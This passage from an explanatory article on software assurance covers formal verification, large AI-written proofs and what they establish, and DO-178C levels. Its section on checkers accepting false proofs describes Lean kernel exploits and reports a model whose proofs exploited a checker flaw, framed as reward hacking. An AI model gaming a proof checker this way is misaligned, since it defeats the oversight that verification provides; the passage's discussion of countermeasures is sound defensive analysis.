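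Supporters can reply that these are reasons to give old evidence less weight, not to discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of counting either all of it or none. They consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer roads. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because measured exposure to adverse conditions falls from 14 to 9 per cent of driving scenarios. In their worst-case calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

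The discount is large even though the software stayed the same and the change was probably for the better. The researchers leave software updates for future work. For an update, the assessor would need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old version's operating record can't provide one.

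## Machine-checked proof as evidence

An operating record takes time to build up, but formal verification can provide evidence before a program has run. It involves proving mathematically that the program, or a model of it, satisfies a specification.

### Proving a short program correct

Suppose the hospital's password checker ends by comparing two sequences of *n* bytes, *a* and *b*. It has calculated *a* from the submitted password, and *b* comes from the user's record. It compares every byte, because stopping at the first mismatch would help an attacker who times the replies.

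```
diff = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] != b[i]:
        diff = diff + 1
    i = i + 1
return diff == 0
```

The precondition is that both sequences contain *n* bytes. The postcondition is that the program returns "true" if and only if the sequences are identical. To connect the two, an engineer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 0 and *n*, and that *diff* is the number of positions (counted from 0) before *i* at which *a* and *b* differ.

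The proof has four steps:

- Before the first pass, *i* and *diff* are both 0. No positions come before position 0, so the invariant is true.
- Suppose the invariant is true when a pass begins. The program adds 1 to *diff* exactly when the bytes at position *i* differ, then increases *i* by 1. The invariant is therefore true again when the pass ends.
- Each pass brings *i* one step closer to *n*, so the loop must end.
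- When it ends, *i* is no longer less than *n*, and the invariant says it is not more than *n*. So *i* equals *n*, and *diff* counts every difference between the sequences. It is 0 exactly when they are identical.

None of these steps depends on the sequences' contents or length, so the proof covers all sequences. Testing every pair of 32-byte sequences would take about 10¹⁵⁴ tests. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this way of reasoning in the late 1960s.

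The proof treats *diff* as a whole number with no upper limit, but a computer stores numbers in limited space. If the program keeps *diff* in a single byte, its largest value is 255, and adding 1 to that gives 0. Two sequences that differ in exactly 256 places would then count as identical, and the checker would accept a wrong password. No test with sequences shorter than 256 bytes could reveal the fault. A proof about the real machine has to show that *diff* + 1 always fits, and it would fail at that step. The engineers could use a larger counter or add the requirement that *n* is at most 255 to the precondition.

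### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq reduce a proof to many small steps. A component called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. Checking a proof this way takes no ingenuity, even when finding it took a great deal, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku. The kernel applies the same rules whether an expert or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

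Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because if a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Machine checking also works for proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. Lean accepted every step. Anthropic also confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main mathematics library, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since a false axiom can make anything provable.

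The kernel itself could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages. Checking a proof with more than one version makes the result less dependent on any single kernel, because the versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

### Five methods by effort and strength

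Full proofs take more work than the other ways to establish facts about code without relying on test runs. The order in the table is approximate.

| Method | How it works | What engineers supply | Use on the comparison loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type system | The compiler rejects code that uses a value in a way its type forbids | Type labels | Rejects a call that passes a number instead of a byte sequence |
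| Static analysis | A tool looks for particular kinds of fault in the code | Usually little | May warn that *diff* could overflow |
| Model checking | A tool explores the possible states of a program or design, often up to a limit | A property and often a limit | Checks all sequences of up to, say, 8 bytes |
| Automated program verifier | A tool turns the code and specification into logical statements, and a solver tries to prove them | Precondition, postcondition and loop invariant | Proves the postcondition for every length |
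| Proof assistant | A person or AI writes a proof, and the kernel checks it | All of the above and the proof | Proves the same, and can connect it to machine code or advanced mathematics |

The methods that take less effort are often enough for a narrow claim, such as the memory safety that Rust's compiler checks. Model checking is also useful before any code exists. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, Amazon Web Services has used the specification language TLA+ to check the design of its DynamoDB database, including how it copies data and handles failures.

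Model checking up to a fixed bound can miss faults that appear only beyond it. Checking the loop on sequences of up to 8 bytes would miss the overflow, which requires at least 256 bytes. An unbounded proof covers sequences of every length.

Automated verifiers do much of the proving themselves, but they often need help. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that users still have to add loop invariants and other hints when the verifier gets stuck, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires. Engineers also have to trust the solver, a large program that usually gives answers without a proof that a small kernel could check. Some tools generate the logical statements inside Lean, where the kernel can check the results, but Lean (2026) reports that this approach has not scaled so far.

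Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls proof assistants the most powerful and trustworthy formal tools, though writing the proofs is slow and error-prone even for experts.

### What proofs used to cost

The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of its C code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years, which works out to about two lines of C per person per working day.

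CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in verifying realistic software. According to the Dafny paper, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Few companies could justify such costs. Many of those few would have had to pay again whenever the code changed, because a change can break a proof even when the new code is correct.

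### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports a much larger effort by Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company. They chose 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated bytes to a library and check for crashes.

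Claude turned fuzz tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorem for each test is that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude proved these theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test begins. Rocq checked the proofs, which concern machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors.

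*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* gives about 600,000 lines for a typical proof, so 239 proofs would come to about 143 million lines, which fits the smaller total better.

The work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine. One was a counter that could drop below zero and make a program write outside its allotted memory while decompressing data. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because large inputs slow the search. Claude also repaired faults and then proved the theorem for the repaired program, so those proofs don't apply to the faulty versions that users may still have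 installed.

Calling these "123 verified libraries" would be an exaggeration, because each library has only about two verified entry points on average, and the theorems don't cover functions that those entry points never call. The theorems also don't require correct output. A decompression library that returned the wrong file would still satisfy its theorem unless an assertion in the fuzz test caught the error. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs that have all their library code built in and run in a simplified model of Linux.

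Such a narrow claim is still useful for code that reads files from untrusted sources, and the same kind of specification worked for all 123 libraries.

### Proving security properties of Signal's code

Google DeepMind attempted to verify more specific properties in November 2026, this time for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks.

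The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys to limit what someone who steals a key can read. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the researchers proved confidentiality and authentication properties, as well as protection after certain kinds of compromise.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models translated Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also wrote Lean definitions of how Arm processors and Linux processes behave. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the compiled program implements it. The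 total matches the 6.5 million lines reported by Libnanews, but the summary of DeepMind's announcement mentions only "over three million".

The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. That is only 0.4 per cent of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code. AI agents audited the work and flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to re-examine. The DeepMind researchers wrote that they had spent most of their effort on specifications, and that deciding what to prove is the hard part once proofs become easy to produce.

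As a check, the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications are strong enough to exclude those two bugs. It is weaker evidence about other bugs, because two is a small sample and the researchers chose flaws that people already understood.

The proofs cover a small test program built around Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not the Signal app itself, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also assume that the basic encryption operations work as described. Tom's Hardware says that if an app contained extra code that copied the user's messages, such a proof probably wouldn't catch it.

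The four-week project also built on years of earlier work. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that previous verification by the Signal Foundation sped it up. For example, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes verified Rust code for one of the encryption methods, and proofs that Cryspen and Signal's developers built up as they wrote the new ratchet.

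### An operating system kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. With the help of Claude Code, the two MIT researchers produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days. (Zeldovich also worked on Anthropic's project with Theorem.)

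One consequence of the theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the only output that can appear is "hello world" or one of the listed errors. For this to be true, the kernel has to start up, load programs, manage memory and handle interrupts correctly. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once, with their steps interleaved in any order, and a power failure at any moment.

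A kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem restricts the output without requiring any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 in an emulator and confirmed that it responds. Their proof doesn't establish that every program keeps making progress, or that one program's secrets can't leak to another. A hospital that ran several programs on one machine would need separate evidence for both properties.

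The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one bug in the official RISC-V model, which is part of the trusted base. Attempting a substantial proof can therefore test the model as well as the program, but only the parts of the model that the proof uses.

If both researchers worked on the project throughout, they spent a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. Their proof is much longer relative to the code, with about 240 lines for each line of kernel code against seL4's 23, but length matters less when nobody has to read the proof. The comparison is limited because the theorems differ and the xv6 researchers could use logical methods and a machine model that others had developed since the seL4 proof. They also had to give the agents a lot of direction, and their instructions came to about three times the length of their paper.

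### Proving source code or compiled code

To support a claim about the installed program, a proof about source code needs a side-claim that the compiler translated the code correctly. CompCert's developers proved such a side-claim for their own compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need one because they proved their theorem about the bytes of the file that an ordinary compiler had produced. If the compiler had introduced a fault that violated the theorem, they could not have completed the proof.

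Another advantage of verifying machine code, according to Keles, is that programs in many languages compile to the same instructions, so one mathematical model of those instructions can work for all of them. Verifying source code requires a model of each programming language.

Microsoft has used machine-checked proof in its work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. A tool called Aeneas translates Rust code into equivalent Lean functions, and AI agents write proofs about those functions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports the verification of 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. Some of the Rust was already in use, and some was experimental, including new algorithms that agents helped to write and prove together.

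One small function finds the remainder when dividing *x* by 3,329. To avoid a division, it multiplies *x* by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from *x*. For *x* = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the answer is 1,671. The precondition is that *x* is less than 6,658, and the postcondition is that the answer is the true remainder. After stepping through the function, Lean automatically proves the three remaining conditions: the second multiplication doesn't overflow, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the answer is right. An engineer could test all 6,658 values instead, but proofs about larger functions that call this one can reuse the theorem.

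The SymCrypt and xv6 proofs rest on different assumptions:

| Part | SymCrypt (source code) | xv6 (compiled code) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | Trusted | Trusted |
| Proof checker | Lean, with some compiled proof tools | Rocq |
| Translation of the program into the proof assistant | Trusted (Charon and Aeneas) | Not needed, since the proof is about the bytes |
| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted |
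| Model of the hardware | Special processor instructions | A whole RISC-V computer |

A part of the system that was trusted rather than verified can fail even if the proof is flawless. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory bug in the Lean runtime it runs on.

A proof about compiled code applies only to one sequence of bytes, so compiling the same source with a newer compiler can require a new proof. The proofs for the 123 libraries concern RISC-V programs, but most people run those libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors. To rely on the proofs, these users must trust their compiler and assume that the source behaves the same way on both kinds of machine. The Signal proof is closer to ordinary use because most phones have Arm processors, but a phone runs a different build from the Linux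 test program.

Source-level proofs are easier to port between machines and suit code that changes often. Ho and colleagues spent about six months on their first proof of one layer of an encryption algorithm. They now need about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm. They don't treat this comparison as a measurement of productivity, because both their tools and the AI models improved during the project. Their proofs don't cover timing leaks, so SymCrypt's developers look for those by fuzzing and analysing the compiled program.

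Even a proof about machine code assumes that the processor follows the model, but engineers can gather evidence for that too. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge that the design of a small RISC-V processor performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. This result doesn't complete the xv6 proof, because the processor is 32-bit and xv6 needs a 64-bit one, but it does show that an assumption in one proof can become the top claim of another.

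### When a proof attempt fails

A failed proof may mean that the program is wrong, but it may also mean that an invariant is too weak or a precondition is missing. Suppose an engineer gives a verifier the comparison loop with only half the invariant, "*i* is between 0 and *n*". That statement is true but doesn't constrain *diff*, so the verifier can't prove the postcondition. The code is correct, and the engineer needs a stronger invariant. If the engineer forgets the precondition that both sequences contain *n* bytes, the proof fails because the specification allows inputs that the checker will never receive.

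A prover can also fail to prove something it used to prove. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes memory-copying code that he had verified seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the newest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer find one. Ochem expected repairs by hand to take several days.

Attempting a proof forces engineers to state conditions that a reviewer might skip. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof attempt on C++ code for a blockchain exposed an operation whose result the language leaves undefined. Ordinary review by Claude had missed it.

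A prover's failure to verify a program should worry engineers more when the prover is better. Suppose they think a program has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. If the prover succeeds on 30 per cent of correct programs, a failure lowers that chance only to 86 per cent. If it succeeds on 95 per cent, a failure lowers it to 31 per cent. As AI provers improve, engineers will have more reason to suspect the code when a proof attempt fails.

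The best way to settle the question is to find a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but makes the program violate the postcondition. For the version of the loop with a one-byte counter, two sequences that differ in 256 places are a counterexample. Engineers can run the program on them and see the wrong answer. DeepMind's test with the two old Signal bugs was persuasive for a similar reason, because the agents proved that the faulty versions were insecure. If they had only failed to prove those versions secure, their own limitations might have been to blame.

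In an assurance case, a failed proof attempt leaves the claim unsupported, and a confirmed counterexample rebuts it. Engineers who have neither a proof nor a counterexample can try a stronger prover, simplify the code to make verification easier, or make a weaker claim that they can support by testing.

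## Checking what a proof of software establishes

Suppose the hospital's supplier announces that its password checker is "formally verified". Keles wants people to stop describing whole programs this way and to name the proven properties instead. A reviewer can identify those properties by asking five questions.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which theorem? | The formal statement and every definition it uses | Some advertised functions have no theorem |
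| About which artefact? | The exact version, and how it got into the proof assistant | A person or an AI model rewrote the code by hand |
| Under which assumptions? | All axioms and preconditions | A precondition excludes inputs that the program will receive |
| With which checker? | The log of a complete run, with version numbers | The build skips some proofs |
| What lies outside? | A list of the unverified code, including the compiler and runtime | Nobody has made such a list |

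### Reading the theorem and its assumptions

In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and Nethermind, a security firm, had used Lean to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube. SP1 is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly, so that nobody else has to run it again. The announcement listed 62 RISC-V instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared the list with the Lean files:

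| What the files contain | Instructions |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the right statement | 51 |
| An unfinished proof | 6 |
| No theorem | 3 |
| A theorem whose assumptions exclude valid inputs | 1 |
| A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other | 1 |

The contradictory theorem was vacuous because a copying mistake made it require the same flag to be both 0 and 1. The corrected theorem was easy to prove, so the instruction itself had been right. Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes from memory with the rule for loading one byte.

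The theorem that excluded valid inputs did not cover a bug in SP1. RISC-V has a jump instruction that adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero. If the sum is 101, the program should jump to address 100. SP1 didn't set the digit to zero, and it rejected 101 because it isn't a multiple of four. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it was true but did not apply to the inputs that triggered the bug. A standard set of compliance tests exposed the bug, which could make SP1 crash on a valid program but didn't let anyone pass off a false result as true, and Succinct Labs fixed it.

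An AI agent found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong load sizes after a researcher told it to list every theorem with its assumptions and compare each with the RISC-V specification. Simpler tools can catch some of these faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for contradictory assumptions and for Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 ÷ 0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Such checks can't determine whether a theorem means what its author intended.

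### Finding the program that the proof is about

If an AI model reads a program and rewrites it in a proof assistant's language, any theorem then proved is about the rewritten version. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to formally specify the code that Etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its servers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the benchmark that included this task, specifications by leading models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

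A mechanical translator is safer, because engineers who find a mistake in one of its rules can correct every program that used the rule. They can also run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This is an easy way to catch some translation errors, though it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

The reviewer also needs the version. Gunton found that the Lean files for SP1 gave no indication of which version of SP1 they described.

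### Cryspen and the proofs that the build skipped

Cryspen maintains libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library written in Rust. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) began publishing bugs it had found in Cryspen's libraries and questioned what Cryspen meant by "high assurance".

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux was still in pre-release and that only some of its modules were verified and covered by the guarantees. Two recent bugs had been in unverified code, one in a fallback for particular processors. Nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and Bhargavan invited people to look for one.

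Symbolic Software then reported three faults in the specifications and proofs. One concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. To decompress a number, ML-KEM multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is the right amount for a different formula that divides by 3,329. For *d* = 1 and an input of 0, it gave

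(0 × 3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 2 = 832,

where the standard gives 0. The Rust code used the correct formula, so nobody could have proved that it met this specification. The mismatch went unnoticed because the build was set to "admit" the proofs in the module that connected the two, which means accepting them without checking. Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified.

Another fault was the false lemma that 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. By default, the build also accepted this proof without checking it, because checking it was slow. The remaining fault was a missing step in the encryption specification.

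None of the three made the shipped code wrong, but they left Cryspen's claim about the code unsupported. Most of the bugs that could hurt users were elsewhere. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal's software.

Bhargavan wrote that developers must reverify all the code before merging any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated build that switched on the full check. Bhargavan's reply came before the three findings and doesn't address them. Symbolic Software sells security reviews, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can repeat its arithmetic or check the build settings. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. The two projects differed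 in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

### A verified library on an unverified runtime

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem leaves a security gap because it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send something else. A library that "compressed" data by copying it unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

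*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a library verified in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent searching for bugs might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 attack files by hand and used several tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the library's own code, but it found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

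The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The processor holds these sizes in 64 bits, so numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the processor stores as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but allows far more data to be read into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow.

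The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A small file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip tool compares the listed size with the actual file before requesting memory.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is better evidence about memory safety than about the theorem. The tools checked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system already rules out in most code, but did not check for wrong output.

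Older verified systems show a similar pattern. When researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In 2017 another group found over a dozen bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) attributes those bugs to the formal specifications and proofs rather than the original descriptions of the protocols. Reviewing only those descriptions would therefore not have revealed the bugs.

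### When the checker accepts a false proof

A proof assistant with a bug in its kernel can accept a proof of a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "this program is secure".

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the disproof depended on no axioms and passed Lean's strictest checking mode. It also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false".

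The forgery relied on two unrelated bugs, according to the Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel didn't check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part but missed a mismatched name inside it, and the proof contained the kind of expression that nanoda would let through. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

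AI models have found several more such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits one to a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol. Altogether, Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs in under two months, five listed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and three in its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). OpenAI's internal models found the last three, including another runtime bug in which a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

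These three need deliberately constructed input, which nobody is likely to write by accident. That gives little assurance when the author is an AI model. Proof assistants were designed to catch honest mistakes, and a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean is building it. Human authors had little to gain from a forged proof and risked their reputations, but a model rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work has an incentive to find a hole in the checker. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying of the July bug, "This is going to keep happening." *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

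It is less clear how often models cheat without being asked. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found no systematic attempt to distort the statements they had to prove, though its detection methods would miss some distortions. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found one model whose proofs exploited a flaw in an old version of Lean, but the two other models tested produced none.

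### Countermeasures and their limits

**Listing axioms.** A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that Lean inserts for an unfinished proof. When *Reward-Oracle* ran this command on its exploiting model's accepted solutions to 659 problems, the number that counted as proved fell from 18 to 10. The paper's search method, which optimized more strongly for acceptance, produced 11 more proofs that relied on the placeholder than simple sampling did.

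*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes another case. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string for an extremely distant position, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor marked the proof as accepted, but its list of axioms contained an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler. Checking this list did not expose the Collatz forgery, whose list was empty. The list also leaves out a theorem's own preconditions, such as the one that hid SP1's jump bug.

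If a proof is also checked with a second kernel, a forger needs flaws in both kernels that the same false proof can exploit. The extra time is modest. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker that takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than Lean's own. The paper also proves parts of the kernel correct. But Lean4Lean's treatment of the relevant definitions was ported from the original, so it shared the July bug. Nanoda, another kernel, also accepted one of the false proofs that OpenAI's models found. A second kernel helps most when different people wrote it from scratch and its users keep it up to date.

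To check that a submitted proof establishes the approved theorem, the reviewer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator checks that every definition used in the statement matches the approved version and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then replays the proof through the kernel. This catches an author who changes the theorem's meaning, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the July bug got past even comparator.

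The approved statement may be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found flaws in 81 of its 161 entries. In seven runs, a model wrote its own specification and proved it equivalent to a flawed reference. Five of those specifications repeated the reference's error or reused its faulty code. In the other two runs, no program could satisfy either specification, so the two were only trivially equivalent.

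Planting known bugs is one way to check what a proof establishes. DeepMind's researchers did this when they restored two old bugs to Signal's code. The same method works on proof checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the July exploit as a test that every kernel should reject. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental kernel rejects all 49 of the bad proofs it was given. Rejecting known bad proofs is a useful minimum, but an attacker will look for one that isn't in the tests.

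**Fuzzing the unverified parts.** The lean-zip search took a weekend and found two bugs, both in parts the proofs didn't cover, so a reviewer has little excuse for skipping this step. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out bugs.

### Is a bug report easier to check than a proof?

Keles argues that a person can check a bug report but often cannot check the important parts of a formal verification. Anyone can run the reported input and see the program fail. A computer can check a proof's steps, but people still have to judge the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover, and a mistake in any of these can invalidate the result.

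One difference between testing and proof, which Dijkstra pointed out, is that a single failure proves that a program has a flaw, but passed tests can't prove that it has none. A proof can, though Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that it moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

Keles also thinks that readers used to rely on a project's reputation for much of the reviewing. Verifying seL4 or CompCert took so much work that readers assumed the theorems were worth proving, and other researchers reviewed and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for researchers to give all of it the same attention.

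Some bug reports are also hard to check, because a bug in a concurrent program may appear only when several threads interleave in a rare order. *Mizzle* (2026) offers a logic in which AI models can write machine-checked proofs that a reported bug is real. Readers then don't have to reproduce the rare interleaving, but they do have to trust Mizzle's definitions, which is part of the problem that Keles describes.

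The main reply to Keles is that people may have to read a specification closely, but it is usually much shorter than the program. Bhargavan gives figures for HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. It contains 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different platforms. In nine years, its developers found errors in the specifications twice, and users found bugs in the 1,800 lines more often. A reviewer who knew what the proofs covered could have concentrated on the specifications and the unverified C, which is about 1 per cent of the code.

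Keles accepts much of this and favours shrinking the trusted parts, for example by proving theorems about compiled programs. The advantage is smaller when the trusted part is large, as with the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proof. A short specification does not help either if nobody tests it. Cryspen's wrong constant went unnoticed on a single line for 18 months, though evaluating that line for an input of 0 would have exposed it.

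## Evidence that certification standards require

Certifiers usually specify in advance what evidence a developer must produce, whereas a developer writing an assurance case can choose what to gather. In civil aviation, the main list of required evidence is DO-178C, which American and European authorities still use as their primary standard for software (Longhurst, 2026, *Explaining DO-178C*).

Aviation authorities certify aircraft and equipment, not software on its own. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the rules. Applicants may propose another way, but they must show that it makes the software equally safe. Those who follow DO-178C must meet every objective for the software's level.

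### Five levels of criticality

The level depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) gives the severities in the table, and Rushby counts the objectives in the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The current edition, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for Level A.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
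| A | Catastrophic, with many deaths | 66 | Each condition's own effect on each decision |
| B | Serious injuries | 65 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Much smaller safety margins | 57 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Annoyance to the crew | 28 | Requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The number of objectives doubles between Levels D and C. At Level D, developers have to show that the software's requirements reflect those of the whole system, and that the finished program meets them. At Level C, they also have to check the stages in between, including the detailed design and the source code.

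Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but they differ in who does the work. Many objectives at the higher levels require independence, which means that someone other than the author has to do the checking. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. Leaving aside checks on test coverage, it lists ten that require independence at Level B but not at Level C, such as whether the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Everything that Level A adds to Level B serves to increase confidence in claims that are already made at Level B.

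Developers using DO-178C get the software level and the system requirements from a separate safety assessment. If the assessors wrongly assign Level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, the developers can meet every Level D objective and still leave out most of the checks the software needed.

### Tracing a requirement to its test

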